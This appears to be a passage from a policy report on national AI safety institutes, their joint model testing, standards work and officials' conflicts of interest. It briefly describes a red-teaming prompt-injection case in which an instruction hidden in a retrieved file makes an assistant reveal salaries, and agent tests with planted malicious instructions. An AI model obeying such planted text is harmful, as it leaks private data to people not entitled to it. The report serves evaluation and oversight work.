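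A company still has to turn each perspective into test questions and data. The institute acknowledged that this takes expertise and some trial and error, which made companies slower to adopt the guide. So it released the open-source tool, with ready-made tests and datasets.

The second guide covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a hostile user would. The institute published it in September 2024 and added a worked example in March 2025, according to its page for *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024). In the example, testers attack a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents and gives them to the model with the user's question.

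Suppose a company has an assistant of this kind that answers employees' questions from internal files. A red team could hide an instruction in one file telling the assistant to reveal everyone's salary, then ask an innocent question that leads it to retrieve that file. If the salaries appear, the team records the question, the file and the answer. The company then fixes the weakness, and the team tries again.

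The guides draw on what developers already do. The Japan AI Safety Institute's summary of its red-teaming guide cites work by Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as NIST's draft on misuse risk. Citing a company's published practices gives the company much less influence than letting it draft the text, but it makes the practices of the largest developers a reference point for everyone else.

Both guides are voluntary. They build on the AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries publish to help companies take precautions voluntarily. Japan's 2025 AI law also relies mainly on voluntary action.

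The institute's work could still gain force through standards and certification. Its staff help run Japan's committee for international AI standards and chaired the drafting of two Japanese standards, one on assessing the impact of AI systems and one for the bodies that audit how companies manage AI. The draft plan includes a certification scheme by the 2028 fiscal year, which could allow customers to insist on a certificate.

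The government also wants the institute to do its own testing. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 staff, about as many as Britain had. That year's supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen the institute, compared with ¥380 million the year before. The draft plan sets lower staffing targets of 60 people in the 2026 fiscal year and 100 by 2028. About 13 of them would be officials on loan from ministries for a year or two.

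With more staff and its own test facilities, the institute would assess whether people could misuse frontier models, for example to make chemical or biological weapons. The plan mentions testing new products from companies that have signed a memorandum of cooperation with the institute, so testing would still depend on the companies' agreement.

Anthropic signed such a memorandum on 29 October 2025, agreeing with the institute to share information on evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on where the technology is going. The Cabinet Office's summary does not include access to unreleased models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, visited Prime Minister Takaichi the same day, and she thanked the company for working with the institute and said she hoped it would invest more in Japan. A government can reasonably want both cooperation and investment, but an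 institute that embarrassed Anthropic would also create difficulties for a prime minister seeking the company's investment. The draft plan gives the institute a similar double purpose, because it is also supposed to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

Other companies take part in the institute's standing groups. About ten firms discuss how to improve the evaluation tool, and more than thirty organisations belong to a working group that tries out safety evaluations in fields such as robotics and healthcare. In October 2025 the institute also started a project to build a Japanese safety benchmark expressly from the developers' point of view.

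The director, Akiko Murakami, is also a managing executive officer and group chief data officer of Sompo Holdings, an insurance group, according to the Cabinet Office. An insurer is more likely to use AI than to build frontier models, so her position differs from that of an official with ties to a developer. It is still the kind of outside interest that Thompson thinks people should disclose, and the government discloses it.

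### South Korea: an adviser to industry with a law behind it

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul. It is an affiliate of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state-funded laboratory. The government had planned to give it between 10 and 20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff. Soon after the opening, Asia Business Daily reported concerns that the institute, as part of ETRI, had too few people for its international work (*Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*).

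South Korea's institute is slightly older than its legal basis, the AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2024. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, the act directs the science minister to establish, designate or operate an institute to research safety risks. This provision is Article 12 in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English edition (2026). A new minister could still change the institute's leadership or priorities, but closing it would be harder than closing a unit that exists only by ministerial decision.

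The act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also imposes duties on companies concerning transparency, the safety of the most powerful systems, and "high-impact" AI. High-impact AI covers areas such as medical devices, drinking water, hiring and loans, according to the definitions in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The EU's comparable safety duties for frontier AI had begun five months earlier, so it is hard to accept Korean officials' claim that theirs were a world first, reported in Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

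South Korea can fine a company that refuses a government inspection or disobeys a corrective order, but its science ministry has promised a one-year grace period first, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Companies are therefore unlikely to be fined before 2027.

The institute does not impose the fines. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, said at the opening that it was not a regulatory agency and would keep safety rules from becoming an obstacle to companies expanding abroad. Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub* quotes him as calling it "a collaborative institution that supports domestic AI companies". Kim made helping companies sell their products part of the institute's job, whereas a British or American director might have said only that safety has this effect.

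The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* describes technical work in stages. The institute first decides which risks are serious enough for the state to manage. Its examples include models that could help someone develop or obtain chemical or biological weapons, or that could get around human oversight. It then develops a framework and carries out evaluations, and it is also building the infrastructure for them. These are instructions for the institute's own researchers, so developers have nothing to comply with yet. However, the choice of risks could matter a great deal later if the ministry used it to decide what a safe model is.

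South Korea's institute is developing this work partly with the United States. In January 2026, about 30 of its researchers met 11 visitors from the US State Department, two national laboratories and the American institute to discuss how AI is changing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. According to the Korean institute's report on the workshop (2026), its researchers are preparing an "AI risk map" that organises emerging dangers to support national security.

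*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that parliament should change Article 12 so that the institute can test systems after their release, monitor failures and publish what it finds. ITIF also wants the act to stop using computing power as a criterion, because how much a system uses is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The change to Article 12 would do more for the institute's independence. Testing systems already in use would make the institute less reliant on what developers choose to show it before release, and a legal duty to publish would make it harder for a minister or a company to suppress an unwelcome result.

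The institute also offers companies a consulting service, which *AI Safety Policy* lists alongside its research and national security work. This could help a small company that has no safety team, but it creates a conflict of interest, as it does in auditing. If the institute advised a company on its safeguards and later tested them, a bad result would also reflect badly on the institute's advice. Keeping the advisers and testers in separate teams would reduce this conflict.

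The Korean institute's formal tie to industry is the AI Safety Consortium, which began on the day the institute opened, with 24 Korean companies, universities and research bodies. Each member presented what it could contribute. The chief technology officer of KT, a large telecoms company, was among the guests at the opening. Members have since contributed to at least one publication, the institute's Korean edition of the International AI Safety Report (2026), to which they added material on Korean law and technology. This seems harmless, and the institute announced it, but readers of a scientific report will want to know which passages came from companies.

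The AI Basic Act has an article on recusal, but it is among the rules for the Presidential Council, which decides national AI policy. No article has a similar title covering the institute, which works much more closely with companies.

### Singapore: a university institute and a public toolkit

In May 2024, Singapore's government made a research centre on digital trust at Nanyang Technological University the country's AI Safety Institute. The university had run the centre since June 2022. The institute receives about S$10 million a year. Its government partner is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the communications and media sector and also promotes its growth.

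This arrangement separates the research from the policy. A university professor does not depend on a minister for her job the way a civil servant does, and she can usually publish her results in a journal. The advantage is smaller if most of the funding comes from one government programme. The institute has also worked extensively with its foreign counterparts and published the detailed reports on joint tests of how models behave in different languages.

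Much of Singapore's practical testing work comes from another organisation, the AI Verify Foundation. IMDA launched the foundation in 2023 with companies including Google, IBM and Microsoft as leading members. Its best-known product for testing language models is Project Moonshot, an open-source tool. A developer or deployer connects it to a model or application, chooses sets of test questions, and gets a score for each set. It also supports red teaming.

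No law requires anyone to use Project Moonshot, and a company that does can choose which tests to run and keep poor scores private. The tool therefore makes it easier for companies to "mark their own homework", in Sunak's phrase. But because the code is public, an outsider with access to the same application can also use the tool to check a company's results. Google and Microsoft's membership matters more for the choice of test questions, because developers prefer tests on which their models do well.

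Singapore also invites outsiders to attack models. The Japan AI Safety Institute took part in the Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge in January 2026 and brought private Japanese security companies with it. Events like this bring in people who know languages and customs that a developer's own testers may not, and who can notice when a question that seems harmless in English is offensive or dangerous in another language.

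### Canada and India: spreading the work among researchers

Canada announced an institute in April 2024 and founded it that November, with C$50 million over five years. It is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department. Its abbreviation, CAISI, was also used by the American institute under its former name. It mainly runs a research programme. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, manages projects that academics propose, while the National Research Council does work that the government requests.

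A programme like this suits a country with strong universities. The government does not have to compete with developers for full-time staff, and academics can study questions that no company would pay for. But a grant may take months to award and years to produce results, which is little help to an official who needs to know this week whether a new model is dangerous.

The institute also backs the British-led Alignment Project alongside Anthropic, though this gives the company no formal say over the Canadian institute. In March 2026 Canada's industry department signed the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), in which the two countries agreed that their institutes would cooperate. Government departments signed it on the institutes' behalf, which shows that neither institute has much separate standing.

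Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025. It follows a "hub-and-spoke" model, in which a central office coordinates projects that universities, research bodies and private partners carry out. The projects are supposed to use Indian data and reflect the country's languages and social conditions. A wider government programme, the IndiaAI Mission, provides the initial budget, which could be as much as 200 million rupees.

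This design lets India draw on its institutes of technology without building a large laboratory first. It also suits the institute's subject, since the harms of a biased model may differ between Tamil Nadu and Punjab. But a network can struggle to test a frontier model, because a developer worried about leaks will be more willing to give an unreleased model to one secure office than to a dozen campuses.

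In October 2024, before the institute existed, Vaishnaw's ministry consulted Meta, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI about it, along with trade associations, the institutes of technology and civil society groups such as Access Now. The ministry then decided that the institute should work on standards and identify risks, but not regulate. The companies probably welcomed this decision, but most other governments had made the same choice by then, so it is weak evidence of the companies' influence.

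### Australia: a small unit inside the industry department

The Australian government announced its institute on 25 November 2025, with funding of A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. The institute is a unit of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Its general manager, Kate Conroy, also leads work on responsible AI in the Royal Australian Air Force. A unit inside a department is quick to set up and can brief ministers directly, but it has no board or budget of its own to protect it from their influence.

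Australia's institute was still incomplete six months later. When Australia signed an agreement with Britain on sharing information and testing methods, the government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), dated 25 May, described the institute as "currently being established". By then the government had signed a memorandum with one of the developers whose models the institute would want to test.

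Tim Ayres, the industry and science minister, and Dario Amodei signed that memorandum on 1 April 2026. The text (Australian Government, 2026) mentions the institute once. The parties intend to hold "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety and security bodies, including the institute, to reach a shared understanding of new capabilities and risks. The memorandum gives the institute no right to see a model before release, choose the tests or publish the results.

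Anthropic described the deal more generously in its announcement, putting work with the institute at the centre of the memorandum. The company said it would share its findings on emerging risks and take part in joint safety and security evaluations, but the signed text does not mention joint evaluations. Since the memorandum has no legal effect, the difference matters mainly for judging what the government secured. If Anthropic later declined a joint test, Australia could cite the company's public promise but not a term of the agreement.

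Most of the document is about the economy. The parties want to study how AI affects mining, farming, health care and finance. They also want to plan for data centres and energy, support start-ups, and find uses for AI in the public service. On the day of signing, Anthropic announced A$3 million in partnerships with Australian research institutions, which will use its Claude models for work on disease and for teaching computer science.

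The department that hosts the institute is therefore also discussing data centres with a company whose models the institute may have to criticise.

The memorandum includes one useful safeguard, a statement that Anthropic gets no preferential treatment in government purchasing, grants or regulatory decisions and that Australia remains free to make similar arrangements with other companies. The government also published the whole text, so outsiders can compare it with the company's account. A clause giving the institute the final say over its own reports would have been a small concession for Anthropic if the company had no wish to influence them.

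The table compares the six institutes. Some of the budget figures are plans or single-year additions, so they are only a rough guide to what each institute spends.

| Country | Founded or announced, and host | Published funding | Main work | Links with companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024; Information-technology Promotion Agency | ¥8.8 billion extra in the 2025 supplementary budget | Voluntary guides and standards; plans to test frontier models | Memorandum with Anthropic; company task force and working groups |
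| South Korea | November 2024; ETRI | 10 to 20 billion won a year planned | Evaluation, policy research and advice to companies, with a basis in law | Consortium of 24 companies and institutions at its launch |
| Singapore | May 2024; Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year | Research and joint testing; partner agency supports public testing tools | Companies belong to the AI Verify Foundation, a separate body |
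| Canada | November 2024; federal industry department | C$50 million over five years | Research programme | Supports a research fund alongside Anthropic and Amazon Web Services |
| India | January 2025; IndiaAI Mission | Up to 200 million rupees at first | Coordination of projects at universities and other partners | Private partners in the network; ministry consulted developers beforehand |
| Australia | November 2025; federal industry department | A$29.9 million over four years | Advice and cooperation on testing; still being set up in May 2026 | Government memorandum with Anthropic |

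## The international network: shared tests and the path to standards

Britain, the United States, seven other countries and the European Union also test models together through an international network. The network cannot instruct its members or the developers. It publishes joint tests and advice so that evaluators in different countries can measure the same thing in the same way.

### Ten members and a new name

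The members launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, six months after the Seoul statement. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) names Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had endorsed the Seoul statement but did not join separately from the EU. Kenya, the only African member, had not endorsed it. India founded its institute two months after the launch and was still not a member in July 2026.

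The network's founders wanted to cooperate on AI safety and reduce harm. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the change, named Britain as coordinator, and linked the network's work to public trust and the adoption of AI. The narrower focus on measurement may have helped keep the group together, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on how to count a model's errors, though each must decide alone how many errors to accept.

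The American centre hosted the San Diego meeting. NIST (2026) reported in February that the preliminary consensus reached there reflected many of the centre's efforts, and promised that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

### Ten languages, two models

In November 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the three joint exercises the network had published by then. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024. It included results in Swahili and Yoruba, but the records show no African participation in analysing them.

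In February 2025, the institutes ran a larger exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages from English to Telugu. They wanted to know whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, and whether a language model can be trusted to mark the answers.

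The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore's institute ran both models in every language, and another model, the "judge", marked each answer as acceptable or not. People at the institutes then marked the answers, and the published safety scores use these human marks.

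On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. The models mostly did slightly worse in other languages than in English. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 percentage points.

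The judge and the human markers disagreed on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. Most often, the model had given a warning and then helped anyway. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named man. The model explained what the test required and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human marker rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

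Translation caused other problems. Canada's institute marked the Cantonese answers under Canadian law and found that one prompt meant to test for copyright violations no longer did so, because it concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. An answer that helped the user copy the poem would pass in Canada but fail in a country where the poem was still under copyright.

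Vij and colleagues name the two models but do not disclose which scored better. Withholding the ranking is defensible in an exercise about methods, but it spares the weaker model's developer embarrassment and does not help buyers choose between the models.

### Agents and their tools

The network published its joint testing exercise on AI agents in July 2025, to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. The United States did not take part, although the cyberattack tests used the American institute's version of one benchmark.

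In the fraud and leakage tests, two agents used simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless requests that either led the agent to a file with a hidden malicious instruction or were easy to handle carelessly. In one task, the agent had to post some tweets from a file, and one tweet in the file contained a password. A safe agent would leave that tweet out or ask the user about it.

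| | Language exercise, February 2025 | Fraud and leakage tests, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Two unnamed models, one closed and one open-weight |
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Test items per language | Up to 699 | 156 |
| Average safety score | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| Disagreement between judge and humans | Up to 18.9% | 15–36% for one judge, 23–41% for the other |

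Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, think the lower scores may mean that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, but warn that the two exercises used different models and tasks. The scoring rules are another reason for caution. An agent failed a harmless but under-specified task if it leaked a password, refused to help or could not use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. The scores therefore count failures to help as well as unsafe behaviour, and Seah and colleagues suggest that separate scores for each kind of task would be more informative than a single overall score.

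Several institutes also examined how changing the test conditions affected results. South Korea's institute varied "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, and found no significant effect on safety scores. In the cyber tests, only one of the two models did markedly worse at high temperatures. The other had further settings that limited its choice of words, which may explain the difference. Two evaluators who report the same temperature may therefore still be running different tests if their other settings differ.

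The cyber testers in Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave their two models 40 difficult and 79 easier hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. The choice of challenges mattered most, while rewording the agent's instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. Uncertainty about the success rate stopped falling after about five attempts, so evaluators with little money could have halved the number of runs with almost no effect on the result.

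In all three exercises, the lead institutes also ran the models. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of them. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, where local knowledge would have been most useful. The documents do not show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles or lacked the means to do more.

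If one institute runs the tests in every language on the same platform, differences between computers can't cause differences between the languages' results, but the other members have to trust that institute's set-up. Japan and Australia reduced this problem in the language exercise by running the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) have since run a joint test of how agents expose sensitive data in ordinary use, a question from the agent exercise.

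### How a test becomes a standard

The rule that people should check an automated judge's scores shows how a method can move towards a standard. It began with a laboratory result, the disagreement over Japanese and Telugu answers. Vij and colleagues concluded in their technical report that automated judges still need human oversight. In July 2026 the network included a similar rule in its first guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which advises evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

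The rule is still only advice. To become an international standard, it would probably have to go through SC 42, the committee on AI that ISO runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) explains how the committee works. Its members, which are national standards organisations, submit proposals. Once the members approve a proposal, a working group of experts drafts the text, and each national delegation has an equal vote. After the standard is published, a health ministry buying a chatbot for Kiswahili speakers could require suppliers to meet it, or a parliament could cite it in a law.

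The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) explains that the guidance is for outside evaluators who assess models for governments and businesses. Its main rule on comparability is that evaluators should score every model in the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on what they want to know. They need identical prompts to compare how two models answer the same customer, but may have to word the task differently for each model to find the most it can do.

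Evaluators should also use separate questions for improving their prompts and for measuring the final result. With 500 science questions, they might use 350 to 400 to improve the prompts and report results only on the rest. If they used the same questions for both, the score could overstate how well the model answers new ones.

The guidance does not deal with agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, or how likely a model is to misbehave, so it would not have covered the British institute's cyber range or its investigation of Mythos 5. It also leaves out the interpretation of results. The American draft it builds on, NIST AI 800-2, does include analysis and reporting, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov.

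### Where developers enter

Developers can influence this process long before anyone votes on a standard, because they supply models and data for the tests. Of the 699 prompts in the language exercise, 251 came from a dataset that Meta developed. A company whose dataset becomes a common test helps decide what counts as a successful attack. Meta had little chance to gain an unfair advantage in this exercise, because neither tested model was its own and the institutes published the prompts.

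Company representatives also attend the network's meetings. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agreed on several principles, including that outsiders should be able to repeat an evaluation. Discussions with industry left open how much evaluators should disclose. Developers have a stake in this question because full disclosure could reveal their models' weaknesses to customers as well as to attackers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that Canada's institute later argued for as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for dangerous details such as data on chemical weapons.

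Companies can also influence the network's guidance through public comments. NIST asked for comments on its draft of AI 800-2 early in 2026, and the network based its guidance on that draft a few months later. A company that persuaded NIST to change a sentence could therefore affect advice in nine other jurisdictions without speaking to their governments.

Companies can take part in ISO and IEC through national delegations and working groups. Fort describes the main standards bodies as generally led by industry. She adds that SC 42's members are mostly general standards organisations that lack deep knowledge of AI and gather the views of interested parties at home. Among those parties, companies usually have the most AI experts, so a delegation may present an industry's view as its country's.

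As a remedy, Fort proposes that the institutes become the delegations' main advisers on AI, because they have technical knowledge and represent the public. This would help only if the institutes are independent. An institute that learned most of what it knows from developers could present the developers' preferences as public advice, giving those preferences more authority.

### Three models of cooperation

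Fort compares three ways for institutes to contribute to international standards. She judges each by its speed, technical expertise and legitimacy (whether the countries and groups concerned would trust it).

| Model | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The governments that signed at Seoul | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and test methods |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul group | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
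| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared terms and technical compatibility |

The Seoul group is small and rich, and Fort expected its members to agree quickly because they share many values. However, China and other outsiders might reject the result, and most of the institutes would need wider mandates and more staff. The present network is close to this model, with Kenya added, but its members are less like-minded than they were in 2024. One member government openly promotes its national interests in the network and asked American developers to delay the British institute's access to new models.

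An agreement between the United States and China would include the countries that lead in AI, and other governments would probably copy it. But it would be hard to reach, because many American officials distrust China's role in standards bodies. Negotiators would probably meet in private, without companies or civil society. That would limit lobbying during the talks but also prevent outsiders from finding mistakes.

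SC 42 had 39 participating and 26 observing members in August 2024, including Brazil, India and Rwanda. It had published 31 standards on AI and was working on 35 more. Its procedures already exist, so this is the easiest of the three models to put into practice. The institutes would have the least influence under this model, because each country sends only one organisation, usually its standards body. ISO and IEC also charge for most of their standards, which makes it harder for a small charity to check whether a company has followed one.

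### Speed against agreement

The cyber tests of July 2025 show the danger of fixing a method too early. Neither model improved much when given more than one million tokens. If a standards body had adopted that limit, it might have stayed in force until 2030, because ISO and IEC usually revise a standard every five years. Nine months after the tests, the British institute found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, although on a longer and harder task. An evaluator who kept to the old limit would have seriously underestimated the model.

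Wide participation takes time, but it catches errors. A Canadian marker noticed the copyright problem by applying Canadian law, and native speakers found harmful answers that the judge had accepted. A few experts from two or three countries could easily have missed both.

Fort would use all three models at once, for different kinds of standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, also wants evaluation practice to develop alongside slower formal standards. A sensible division would leave token budgets and test questions to the institutes, which can revise them within months. ISO and IEC could take on rules that should still make sense in five years, such as scoring every model the same way and checking automated judges against human ones.

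Even the faster track, the network's own guidance, has been slow. The network took 17 months to get from the language exercise to guidance on automated tests, and in July 2026, a year after testing agents, it was still planning its guidance on them. The institutes have contributed less to formal standards bodies. Fort found in 2024 that they had played little part in SC 42's work, though Japan's institute has since become more involved through its national standards committee.

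## Officials who come from developers or leave for them

Collin Burns had worked as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, so he knew the technology well and had ties to two of the companies whose models the American centre tests. He gave up shares in Anthropic and moved across the country to lead the centre in April 2026, but held the post for four days. Institutes recruit from developers because few other people have the necessary experience, and developers hire from institutes for much the same reason.

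### A director removed after four days

The Commerce Department gave no detailed reason for replacing Burns. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. She writes that he was still onboarding. Tom's Hardware says he was already in the job when the administration pushed him out, and cites a *Washington Post* report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the same report as saying that the administration removed him after the White House realised he had worked for the company.

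The conflict-of-interest concern was real. A director helps decide which models the centre tests and how it words its findings, so Burns would have been judging the work of recent colleagues. Giving up his shares removed the most obvious financial interest, but he still had friends at Anthropic and might have gone back to work there. Federal ethics rules already address such conflicts by keeping a new official out of matters involving a recent employer. Commerce could have argued publicly that a director who had to stay out of matters involving Anthropic would be of limited use, but it did not.

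The reported explanation also suggests political interference. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models, and the reported objection concerned only Anthropic, although Burns had also worked at OpenAI. A conflict-of-interest rule would treat former employees of both companies alike. If a director's job depends on which developer the White House is quarrelling with, later directors have a reason to avoid findings that help a company the White House dislikes or embarrass one it favours.

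Burns's successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, had no comparable reported tie to a developer. Burns's case is a discouraging precedent for other researchers thinking of leaving a developer, because he made the financial sacrifice that ethics rules encourage and lost the job anyway.

### Paul Christiano's two roles

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the American institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the appointment in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI's commercial company.

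He almost certainly still had a government role when he joined the board, though news reports disagreed about this. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* said that he "served" as an adviser to the centre, suggesting he had left. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) said that he had left the centre but remained a senior technical adviser at a safety office in the Commerce Department. The OpenAI Foundation wrote that he "is" a senior adviser at the centre, and added in a footnote that, as an adviser, he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He would not need to recuse himself if he had left the government.

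He is a director of the foundation and a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. Axios incorrectly reported that he was a director of both. He also sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. According to a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, quoted in the online discussion of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, the committee can halt the release of a model.

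His recusal rightly extends beyond evaluations of OpenAI's own models, because OpenAI might benefit if he tested a rival's model and found it dangerous. But it means the government cannot use one of its most experienced evaluators to evaluate models. The two exclusions also leave some doubt about whether he may work on general guidance. The practices for handling runaway agents that the centre published in October apply to every frontier developer, and the footnote does not make clear whether such a document counts as an OpenAI-related matter. There is no public evidence that he worked on those practices.

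Recusal limits what he does next, but he still knows what he learned before September while working on government tests of several companies' models. Federal rules forbid officials from using confidential information for private benefit, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether such knowledge had influenced his advice in a boardroom.

In the same discussion, Christiano said he held no OpenAI shares when he joined NIST and still held none. He confirmed signing OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, but disputed a reader's account of its legal and practical effects. In May 2024, soon after his government appointment, OpenAI said it would release most former employees from such promises. Such a promise is a conflict of interest that would not appear in a list of shareholdings, so an institute should ask about it before hiring anyone to judge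 a former employer.

In his first public statement as a director, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He estimated that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. Some readers welcomed having a critic on the committee. Another saw the appointment as part of companies' capture of AI safety, and resigned from a research community in which Christiano is influential.

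The *Financial Times*, as relayed by Financial News, reported that Christiano left the body that oversees Anthropic when he joined the American institute in 2024. Two years later he joined OpenAI's board without leaving the government. The earlier arrangement was cleaner because nobody had to decide, case by case, which of his two duties was at stake.

### Hogarth, Kelly and Leung

Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur and investor, had investments in Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera when he became chair of Britain's AI taskforce in June 2023. These fell directly within the taskforce's scope, and he agreed to divest them. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, said that the safeguards would apply from the start of his role and promised regular checks as the taskforce's work changed. The Department for Science, Innovation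 and Technology later published his declarations in *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024), and updated the page in February 2025 when it reappointed him as chair of the institute.

Owning shares is among the easier conflicts of interest to deal with, because selling them ends the direct financial interest. A possible future job is harder, because an official may not yet know that she will want one. Elizabeth Kelly came to the American institute from the White House, where she had advised President Biden on economic policy, according to TIME. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she left in February 2025 after a year as director. Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* describes her as head of beneficial deployments at Anthropic, one of the two companies that signed testing agreements with the institute while she led it.

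Her later job is no evidence that she favoured Anthropic. The institute announced both agreements together and described them in similar terms. But she had no earlier career at a developer, so a check of her past employers would have raised no concerns. Only rules on seeking work while in office, and on what officials may do after they leave, cover a move like hers.

Some people leave senior jobs at an institute without joining a company. Jade Leung gave up two full-time posts, as the British institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason. She became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover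 Institution. A university fellowship raises less concern than a seat on a developer's board, but the institute would still need to know who funds the work.

### The rules on shares and later jobs

American law relies on criminal statutes and detailed federal regulations. Britain relies mainly on codes of conduct and agreements with individual appointees.

| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
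| Disclosure | Senior officials file public financial reports; many others file confidential ones | Officials and appointees declare interests that could conflict with their duties |
| Shares | An official may not work on a matter that affects her own finances, with limited exemptions and waivers | The department and the official agree on a remedy, such as divestment or recusal |
| Looking for a job | An official must withdraw from matters affecting a company with which she is discussing employment | An official should report an approach that could create a conflict |
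| Later employment | Limits on representing others before the government, but no general ban on joining a developer | Senior officials need clearance for many jobs for two years; conditions may include a waiting period or a ban on lobbying |

The main American provision, section 208 of title 18 of the United States Code, makes it a crime for an official to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect her financial interests. The interests of her spouse, her minor children and any organisation she serves as a director count as her own. Christiano's seat on the foundation's board therefore creates a legal conflict even though he owns no shares, because the foundation has a large stake in OpenAI.

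Suppose an engineer leaves a developer to run cyber evaluations at the American centre. Employees who resign usually lose their unvested shares (those they have not yet fully earned), but her company will still give her 1,000 of them, worth $300 each, in 18 months. In her first week, the centre asks her to test the company's new model. If her report delayed the release and the share price fell by 10 per cent, her shares would be worth $30,000 less.

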